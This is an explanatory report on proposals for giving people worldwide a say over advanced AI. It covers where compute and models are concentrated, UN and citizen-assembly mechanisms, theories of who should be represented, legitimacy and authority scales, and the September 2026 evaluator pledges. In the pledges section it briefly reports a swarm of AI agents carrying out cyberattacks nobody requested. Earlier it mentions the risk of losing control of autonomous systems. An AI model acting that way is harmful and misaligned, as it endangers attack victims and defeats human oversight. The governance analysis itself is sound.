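# Giving humanity a say over advanced AI: proposed mechanisms and the authority they would carry

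## Who decides about advanced AI now, and what has been proposed

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, including systems that would surpass people at most tasks. A general-purpose system can do, or be adapted to do, many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about a rash. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. It is the first publication of a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Only a few companies and state projects, known as frontier developers, build the most capable systems, and almost all of them are American or Chinese. Governments, UN bodies and researchers have proposed ways of giving everyone else a say over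 what these developers do. A few of these mechanisms already exist in a weak form, while others have only been proposed or are used only in fields unrelated to AI.

### Where the building happens

Training a frontier model takes data, engineers and many thousands of specialised chips. The United Nations panel put 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Those shares match a May 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. By that estimate, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, compared with 10% in the older figures.

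Chips do not always belong to the country where they are located, so figures by location can overstate how much computing power the host country controls. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That estimate excludes smuggled chips, which may be a serious omission, because Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled through 2025 make up about a third of all the computing power in China.

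Counts of models show the same pattern. The United Nations panel credited American institutions with 59 "notable" models in 2025, Chinese ones with 35 and the rest of the world with 13. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives lower numbers, taken from a February 2026 snapshot of a list that Epoch AI curates by hand. Epoch AI keeps adding models to the list, which probably explains the difference.

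| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations |
| AI computing power by where chips ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations |
| Notable models, 2025 (February 2026 snapshot) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |

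Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released 42 of the 95 models in the Stanford count. Universities working alone released one.

The list of notable models is much broader than the frontier, where the gap between the United States and China is small. On 3 December 2026 the highest-scoring public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The best model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let others run and modify it) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An Anthropic model had reached the same score as Kimi 93 days earlier. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported this comparison, made by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

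Downloadable weights let outsiders keep sensitive data in their own country, and the developer cannot withdraw access later. But they give nobody a say in how the developer trained the model, and few people who could download the largest models could run them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips in its set-up for an earlier Kimi model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

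Within this small group of builders, private companies make most of the important decisions: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*). Companies also judge for themselves when a model has become dangerous. Nicolas Miailhe writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but that they share no benchmark and have moved the thresholds as competition has intensified. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

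States still have real power over these firms. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, points to their control of markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. Some of the inputs come from outside the two leading countries. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and each has at least 80% of its world market. But governments have this kind of power only if they host something the developers need or govern a market too large to lose, and most do neither.

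### Which states have been in the room

Most governments have also been missing from the talks that states hold among themselves. The usual evidence is a count in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body formed in October 2023. The advisory body took seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies (2019)
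- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven large industrial democracies (2023)
- the declaration of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024)

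Seven states were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none in the western group.

The finding that seven states joined all seven initiatives largely reflects which initiatives the advisory body chose. One is a G7 statement, so no state outside the G7 could have joined them all. The count of 118 states that joined none is more informative, but it also depends on the selection. The advisory body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and including any of the UN texts would have brought the number of absent states close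 to zero. The count also stops in 2024, before the UN created its own AI bodies open to every member, although the United Nations panel was still citing the figure in July 2026. Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, the initiatives produced only non-binding texts, so the absent states were excluded more from discussions than from binding decisions.

### The case for a wider say, and the case against

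The complaint is that AI's risks and the changes it brings reach people who had no part in the decisions. The UN warned in a press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Some harms are worst far from the developers. The United Nations panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and poorer countries have less capacity to cope with misuse. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that countries come to depend on systems designed with other places in mind, which then become the standard whether they fit or not. Developers could also lose control of a highly autonomous system. The panel thinks nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this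 out, and the effects would be unlikely to stop at a border. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued, in remarks reported by UN News (2026), that every delay in agreeing on common rules leaves governments and the public with less influence over where AI leads.

One argument for leaving these decisions with those who make them now is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and people who cannot judge a question may well decide it badly, including on safety. Another is that developers answer for their products to customers, courts and regulators at home, while a foreign delegate faces no consequences if the advice turns out wrong. AI also changes quickly. One study cited by the United Nations panel found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, so a body that meets once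 a year would generally be discussing models that developers had already replaced. Rules that come too early can also drive work elsewhere. Chesterman gives the example of American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. Governments in the race have largely behaved as if they accept these arguments. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) judges that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025.

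The argument that developers should decide because they know the most is weaker than it looks, partly because they withhold information from everyone else. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers can also know how a system works without knowing how much risk other people should bear. The argument that decisions must be made quickly seems sounder, but it only counts against slow procedures, and giving outsiders a say need not be slow.

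### Being consulted and deciding

Consultative standing is a right to be heard, with no duty on anyone to follow what is said. Tenants have it when their landlord invites them to a meeting about replacing the lift, hears them out and then orders whichever lift she likes. A decision right is a formal power to adopt, block or change a decision that others must then follow. Residents who jointly own their building hold one if its rules require a majority to vote for major work before it goes ahead.

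Consultation can influence a decision, as when a tenant persuades a landlord that a new lift is too narrow for a wheelchair. A right to decide can be trivial if it covers only the colour of the doors. The difference matters when the two sides disagree, because a landlord can go ahead over tenants' objections unless the tenants have the right to decide. Real mechanisms often fall somewhere in between, and a five-grade authority scale covers the range from being heard to making binding decisions.

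Proposals to give people worldwide a say over advanced AI most often go through the UN General Assembly. Each of the 193 member states has one vote there, so India, with over 1.4 billion people, counts the same as Tuvalu, with about ten thousand. Under the UN Charter, most questions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, and important ones, such as peace and security, need two-thirds. The resulting resolutions are usually recommendations, which governments can ignore without breaking any law. The main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and the bodies it creates. The Security Council can issue binding orders to states on matters of peace and security, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

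The Assembly often adopts resolutions without a vote. Diplomats negotiate a text until no state objects strongly enough to demand a vote, and the president then declares it adopted by consensus. States can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, and often put their reservations on record afterwards. This process gives small states some influence over the wording, but it also encourages wording vague enough for every state to accept. The Assembly adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on AI this way. It can create a body to study or discuss AI and urge governments to act on what they hear, but it cannot order a frontier developer to do anything.

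### What people have proposed

One family of proposals works through universal UN bodies, since nearly every state already belongs. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes two that exist now. The UN AI Panel's 40 experts assess the science, and the AI Dialogue is an annual meeting open to all member states and other participants, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027. Some proposals would build much more on this base. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, calls for a whole system of AI safety and governance centred on the UN.

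Voting rules matter once a body of states has something to decide. The simplest rule gives each state an equal vote. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes based on population, money, technology or another measure. A double majority requires a proposal to win two majorities, for example one among the members and one among those who pay.

Citizens' assemblies bypass governments. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble a population, in this case the world's, and the members learn about the subject, deliberate and make recommendations. A deliberative poll also begins with a random sample, but it produces survey results. Researchers question participants before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it, and the change in their answers suggests what a better-informed public might think.

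Benefit-linked membership offers states a share of AI's benefits, such as access to systems, computing power or money, if they join an arrangement and keep its rules. Miailhe makes a related proposal in The Korea Times. Countries that cannot afford their own frontier models would pool their budgets and researchers in what some call a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. He expects the pool to give them leverage and a better claim to help check what the leading developers build.

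## Deciding whose say it is: governments, peoples or those affected

A vote at the UN, a world election and a panel of people harmed by AI would give different outsiders a say. UN members are states, and governments speak for them. A world election would count individuals equally wherever they live. A panel of the harmed would include people because AI affects them, regardless of nationality. A designer has to choose among these, or combine them, before deciding much else.

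Erman and Furendal (2025) point out in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the right choice depends partly on why outsiders should have a say at all. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reason for letting the public, and not only experts, decide what values AI systems follow. One is that public control would bring better results. The other is that it is wrong for some people to impose their values on everyone else, even if the results are good. A designer who cares only about results mainly needs people who know things the developers don't, such as a nurse in Nigeria who notices that a model gives unsafe advice in Hausa. If the concern is imposition, it is wrong to exclude people even when including them would not have changed the outcome.

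### Governments speaking for states

Governments are the easiest representatives to find, because nearly all of them already have diplomats at the UN with authority to negotiate and vote. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that a representative has democratic authority only if people have authorised it to decide for them. People can do this directly, as EU citizens do when they elect the European Parliament, or through a body they elected, as when member governments appoint the European Commission. A diplomat from an elected government has this authority indirectly. Because a frontier developer represents only itself, it lacks democratic authority however many users it has.

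Many governments speak for people who never chose them. China, for example, holds no competitive national elections, yet its diplomats speak for over a billion people. Elections don't remove the problem entirely. Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025), in *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, describe how citizens' preferences pass through domestic institutions before they shape what a government does in an international body. Much of what citizens want can be lost in that process, since very few voters choose a party for how it would instruct a UN delegate. Some people have no government at the UN to speak for them, such as those in Taiwan, which is not a member.

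If a mechanism bypassed governments, it would be unclear who would carry out its decisions, because governments hold the legal powers needed to inspect a data centre, fine a company or stop a shipment of chips. Chesterman makes a similar objection to a 600-page book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in which he found the word "we" more than 400 times. He argues that explaining why "we" need global rules does not explain why the states and companies with power would create them.

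This is a good argument for giving governments a part, but a weaker one for giving only governments a say. In Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and the democracy campaigner Rich Wilson point to the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to national referendums and then to new laws. Citizens made the recommendations, and the state carried out the result. Developers can also act on a decision without waiting for a government. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world should join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. A company that agreed to this could presumably withdraw later, so a mechanism meant to last would still need law behind it.

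### A parliament for the world's people

The most developed plan for representing people rather than states is a UN Parliamentary Assembly. Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, two American scholars of international law, made a well-known case for a global parliament in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001. They wanted voters to elect its members directly. Because members would not represent states, they could vote across national lines, as members of the European Parliament do. Falk and Strauss thought a treaty among 20 to 30 varied countries would be enough to start, and that pressure from citizens elsewhere would bring in more countries.

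The campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, which began in 2007, proposes a more gradual route. National parliaments would at first choose members from among their own legislators, though any country could hold a direct election instead. The UN General Assembly could create the body under Article 22 of the Charter, which lets it set up subsidiary bodies. This avoids amending the Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block. The new body would begin as an advisory one because the General Assembly cannot give a subsidiary a power over states that it lacks itself. Governments are also more likely to agree to a body that cannot overrule them.

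Supporters expect its powers to grow, as the European Parliament's did. That parliament began in 1952 as a gathering of national legislators with few powers. Voters first elected it directly in 1979, and it now makes most EU law jointly with governments. But its member states were all democracies that had already agreed to share some of their lawmaking, and the UN's members have made no such agreement.

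A parliamentary assembly would improve on a body of diplomats because a parliament's delegation can include the opposition. It would do much less for people in one-party states, whose legislators would arrive with the same instructions as their diplomats. Equal representation is also hard to arrange. If 700 seats were allocated strictly by population, each would represent nearly 12 million people, and more than half of the UN's member states have fewer people than that. Any workable version would therefore give small countries extra seats, so their citizens would have more representation per person than those of large countries.

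Landemore and Wilson, who are close to the campaign, list the parliamentary assembly among the "We The Peoples" campaign's proposals for a more inclusive UN. For AI, however, writing in early 2024, they recommend a permanent global citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lottery. Their main reason is that developers face a conflict between profit and human welfare and should not set their own limits. An elected parliament could address that concern just as well. They hoped the citizens' assembly would be launched at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's AI advisory body at the time, writes that there was no appetite or money at the summit for ambitious new institutions.

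Parliaments can already take limited part in the UN's talks through the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments. The IPU attended the first AI Dialogue and two other UN-linked meetings in Geneva in July 2026 (IPU, 2026). This requires no new institution, but it gives parliaments no power over what governments then do.

### Dahl's doubt about international democracy

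Robert Dahl, one of the leading democratic theorists of the twentieth century, argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international body "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Democracy requires citizens to have real influence over decisions, and even in established democracies they find it very hard to control foreign policy. International bodies are larger and further away, and they lack the elections and organised interest groups through which citizens hold national governments to account. Dahl therefore saw no reason to expect people to gain as much control over them as they have over their own governments. Constituency sizes in a world parliament support his argument, since each member of a 700-seat chamber would represent about 12 million people, compared with about 760,000 for a member of the US House of Representatives.

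The best reply to Dahl comes from Moravcsik (2004), who argues in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* that critics hold international bodies to an ideal that no country meets. Real democracies leave many decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, to courts and expert agencies, partly because most citizens have neither the time nor the wish to study them. He says an international body deserves the benefit of the doubt if it does about as well as the national systems it partly replaces. He thinks the EU meets this standard because it has a narrow mandate, internal checks, indirect control by elected governments and a parliament with growing powers, but he warns against assuming that other bodies would.

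A resident of Kenya has practically no influence over what advanced AI an American developer releases, so even a remote and clumsy world body could give her more. An American voter already has some influence through Congress and would have to share it with the rest of the world. Dahl's objection is therefore much stronger for citizens of the countries where the developers are than for everyone else. It also depends on the body's authority. A purely advisory assembly would take no control away from any voter, so the objection gives little reason to oppose one, though it is a good reason not to call it a world democracy.

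### The people AI affects

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain a milder climate and others get worse storms, but only Texas and the United States have any legal authority over him. Similarly, a developer in California may decide to release a frontier model under Californian and American law, while the effects reach people who can vote in neither place.

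Dahl wrote in 1970 that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it could extend the vote to foreigners. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

The philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle to its logical conclusion in his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. A democracy cannot choose its first electorate by voting, because it would already need to know who may vote. Giving the vote to those affected does not solve this, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are.

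Suppose the question is whether to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If the developer releases it, criminals might use it to shut down a hospital in Peru, but if it withholds the model, the hospital might miss a flaw that criminals later exploit by other means. Nobody can say beforehand which patients the decision will hurt. Goodin concluded that the vote should go to everyone who could be affected by any possible decision. Here, that means almost everyone on earth, voting through representatives.

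One way to make this less sweeping is to count only serious effects, such as threats to health or livelihood. Another is to limit what people vote on rather than who votes. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues for this and holds that the range of voters could ideally be unlimited. Foreigners might then have a say over the release of frontier models but none over American schools. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether the votes of people who are more affected should count for more. Fung and Gray count other forms of influence besides a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. A mechanism that gives people a hearing but no vote can therefore satisfy the principle, which makes it easier to satisfy than its supporters may want.

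People not yet born are a harder case, since AI may shape their lives more than anyone's. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks the principle does not require including them, because present decisions cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. A familiar argument for such a view is that a different decision would cause different people to be born, so nobody in the distant future is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Many people find this hard to accept, and it does not cover children born in the next few decades, who may live with the results of choices developers are making now. These children cannot vote, so somebody would have to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and public bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's formal recommendations.

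The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to those whom a rule binds, based on the old idea that a government may force people to obey only laws they helped make. A treaty requiring outside tests of AI systems before release would bind a handful of developers and the states that signed it, so they would have a claim to help write it but the Peruvian hospital would not. If governments made no rules, nobody would be bound and so nobody would have a claim, even though the lack of rules is a large part of what outsiders complain about.

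But the principle reaches further than it first seems to. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states often apply their laws to foreigners abroad, for example on counterfeiting and terrorism. American export controls on AI chips also bind companies in other countries, so a data-centre operator in Malaysia who must obey them has a claim to a say in them under either principle.

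### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about how AI is built and used. (Companies often use “democratizing AI” to mean just that more people will be able to use it.) He thinks the demand rests on a mistake about legitimacy. In his view, something needs democratic approval if, for instance, it has a pervasive impact on people's lives, but AI never has that impact alone, because it always works inside an institution that already had the power. A program that predicts reoffending matters because a court relies on it. It is therefore the court, not the program, that needs democratic approval, and democracies already have ways of governing courts.

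Extra participation would then mostly duplicate what already exists. Better-off people would also tend to dominate it, because the worst-off have the least time, money and connections. Himmelreich also thinks broad participation creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that already make decisions.

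Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer that some institutions, such as search engines and social networks, would have little power without their algorithms. Frontier developers look like an even clearer example. The claim that participation is redundant also assumes that existing institutions answer to the people affected. Better American agencies would help Americans, but they would still not answer to Kenyans. Himmelreich's argument is therefore fairly strong within a well-run democracy but weak across borders, where there is often no accountable institution for participation to duplicate.

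His point about cost is stronger. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who cannot take part. Both would help, but a mechanism that relies on volunteers will probably attract the wrong people.

Wielinga and Buijsman also believe that having a say matters apart from the result, and cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a program divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the program worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may simply have discovered that no better division was available.

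### What each answer rules in and out

| Who is represented | What this rules in | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| States, through governments | Treaties, and enforcement through national law | Opposition parties, Taiwan (at the UN), and companies as voting members |
| Individuals, counted equally | World elections, or a lottery that gives everyone the same chance | Extra seats for small states, or extra votes for the countries where developers are based |
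| Everyone affected | A say for foreigners, trustees for future people, and different members for different questions | Leaving decisions with worldwide effects to the developer's home country |
| Everyone bound by a rule | Seats for developers and for states that must enforce the rule | Most of the public, unless the rule binds them too |

A design can also combine these groups, commonly by reserving seats for companies and civil society. In the most plausible mix for advanced AI, people chosen by election or lottery would say what they want and governments would carry it out. The rules would then have to cover disagreements between the two. If a world assembly asked to delay the release of some kind of model and governments objected, the rules might let governments ignore the request, require them to explain their refusal publicly, or let them reject it only by a two-thirds vote.

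## How to test a mechanism for legitimacy and authority

A world assembly that governments can ignore has far less power than one they can overrule only by a two-thirds vote, even if organisers chose the members of both in the same way. Anyone judging a proposal therefore has to assess both its legitimacy and its authority. Scholte (2019), a scholar of global governance, defines authority as the power to rule, and legitimacy as the belief that rulers use that power appropriately. Surveys can measure legitimacy in this sense, but philosophers more often ask whether a body deserves acceptance. Being accepted and deserving acceptance are different, since people can accept a bad body or reject a good one.

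### Three kinds of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf thought the European Union's power could be justified in two ways (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*). It could have input legitimacy, which is acceptability that comes from the people governed having taken part in decisions or been represented, or output legitimacy, which is acceptability that comes from results that serve them. If a village votes on where to dig a well, the well has input legitimacy even if it runs dry. If an engineer digs a good well without asking anyone, it has only output legitimacy.

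In a 2013 article on the EU, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from an open, accountable and fair process between input and result. It covers committee work, drafting and meetings with lobbyists, which voters rarely see.

| Kind of legitimacy | Questions to ask about a proposal |
|---|---|
| Input | Who can take part or choose the members, and who cannot? Do they have their say while the decision can still change? |
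| Throughput | Does the body publish its evidence and reasons? Who picks and pays its staff and experts? Can an outsider challenge a mistake? |
| Output | What would happen differently because of the body, and by when? Does it have the information and money to bring that about? Who would bear the costs? |

Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may put up with having no say over a central bank if prices stay stable, or forgive an elected government for a policy that fails. A good process cannot legitimize a body that nobody chose and that achieves nothing, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent process discredits a body no matter how many people took part or how good its results are.

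Suppose organisers choose a global assembly by a perfect lottery, but a frontier developer secretly pays for it and picks the experts who brief the members. The assembly's recommendations might still be sensible. But once the payments become public, nobody can tell what the members would have recommended after hearing other experts, however fairly they were chosen.

Schmidt's claim is probably too strong as a prediction about what the public will tolerate. Most people never learn how an international body works, and those who like its decisions have little reason to find out. The claim is more convincing as advice to designers, because a bad process makes it hard to trust any other evidence about the body.

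### Five grades of authority

| Grade | What the body can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | Give its view | Charities with consultative status at the UN, which can make statements at some meetings |
| Must be answered | Oblige decision-makers to reply | A European Citizens' Initiative with a million valid signatures, to which the European Commission must respond |
| Sets the agenda | Choose what others decide on | The European Commission, which usually has the sole right to propose EU laws |
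| Decides unless overridden | Make a decision that stands unless others reject it | A World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute panel, whose ruling stands unless all members reject it or a party appeals |
| Decides with binding effect | Make a decision that others must follow | The UN Security Council, when it imposes sanctions |

A body that others must hear or answer has only consultative standing. Decision rights begin where its decision stands unless someone overrides it.

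The verbs in a founding text usually show the grade of authority. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly "may make recommendations", while members agree to "carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The voting rule shows who can block a decision, and a unanimity rule gives every member a veto. The budget clause shows who could punish the body for a decision by cutting its funding. A body that has to ask developers for money each year has a good reason to avoid displeasing them. A duty to reply has little effect unless the text states who must reply and by when, and requires them to give reasons. The exit clause shows how long a member would remain bound by a decision it disliked.

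Written rules can overstate a body's power. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, unless the two sides have agreed on another way to handle appeals.

A body's grade measures its authority, not its legitimacy. The Security Council is at the top of the scale, yet five states hold vetoes there largely because they were on the winning side in 1945. An assembly could represent humanity perfectly and still have no power. But a body with more authority needs a better claim to it. Few people would object to an unelected panel that publishes advice on AI, but many would object if the same panel could shut down a data centre.

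### Testing the September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face.

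Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

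Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", but society had no formal part in the pledges. Altman had been discussing the subject inside OpenAI for weeks, but he matched Amodei's offer within hours, leaving no time to consult anyone else about it. Employees may have had some influence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) notes that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies had called on Washington to support an international slowdown. Some outsiders whose cooperation the plan needs were hostile. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

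The pledges therefore do badly on input. This matters less for the evaluators, since a company hardly needs public permission to let them into its own offices. It would matter a lot for a limit on speed, which would affect everyone who hopes to gain from AI or fears it.

The companies then worked out the terms in private with evaluators they had chosen. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

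The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October was more open. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs approval to publish. Judged on throughput, the pledge has produced one fairly good process and several doubtful ones.

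Evaluators inside a company could catch it breaking its own safety rules, or find a problem in training that tests of the finished model would miss. OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with four evaluators, are narrower. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

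The science of testing AI models is also weak. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure test results mean much outside the test setting. Admitting evaluators also does not in itself slow any developer down, and Amodei's plan leaves most of the slowing to agreements with rivals and governments.

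Nobody outside the companies can make them keep the pledges, except perhaps METR, which may have rights under its own agreement. Users and foreign governments have no such rights. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors, among other controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump* (2026).

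Companies can also revise a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) found that the company released a model at the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Both statements can be true, but an outsider who had relied on the original promise could do nothing about the change.

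METR's grade on the authority scale is "heard". It has much better access than most bodies at that grade, and its right to publish lets it embarrass Anthropic. Most people in the world aren't on the scale, since they can read METR's reports but have no right to comment on them.

The same promise could carry much more authority. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for developers to stop work when a model proves dangerous, describes four versions, from a voluntary pause under public pressure to one required by law. Amodei had called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* (2026). He said he was starting with voluntary steps because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026).

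In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further and outlined a law that would cover embedded evaluators and speed limits. Such an American law could create real decision rights, but only for American officials.

### What makes people accept an international body

Whether people would accept a new AI body is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from experiments on older organisations. In late 2016 Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, with at least 1,358 in each country. Some read one favourable sentence about an international body, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing, and everyone then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. The experiment covered the UN's work on security and on climate change, and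 the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

All six kinds of sentence raised confidence. The researchers sorted them into procedure and performance, but they also fit fairly well into the three kinds of legitimacy.

| What the sentence described | Closest kind of legitimacy | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Output | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Throughput | 0.46 |
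| Open decision-making | Throughput | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Output | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Output | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | Input | 0.26 |

These effects are modest, though the largest is about the size of the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF in the control group. The smallest effect, from a fairer share of votes, suggests that this change may do little to win people over. The exact order of the effects means little, because they are close together and each depends on the particular sentences used. The effects also varied by subject, and for climate change none of the sentences made a statistically significant difference.

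The researchers used only favourable sentences, so the experiment can't show whether a bad process destroys confidence, as Schmidt would expect it to. They do cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

Telling people that a body is powerful has had mixed effects on how legitimate they think it is. *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2019) surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about climate policy. Neither majority voting among states nor automatic enforcement at home significantly changed the average respondent's view of the arrangement's legitimacy.

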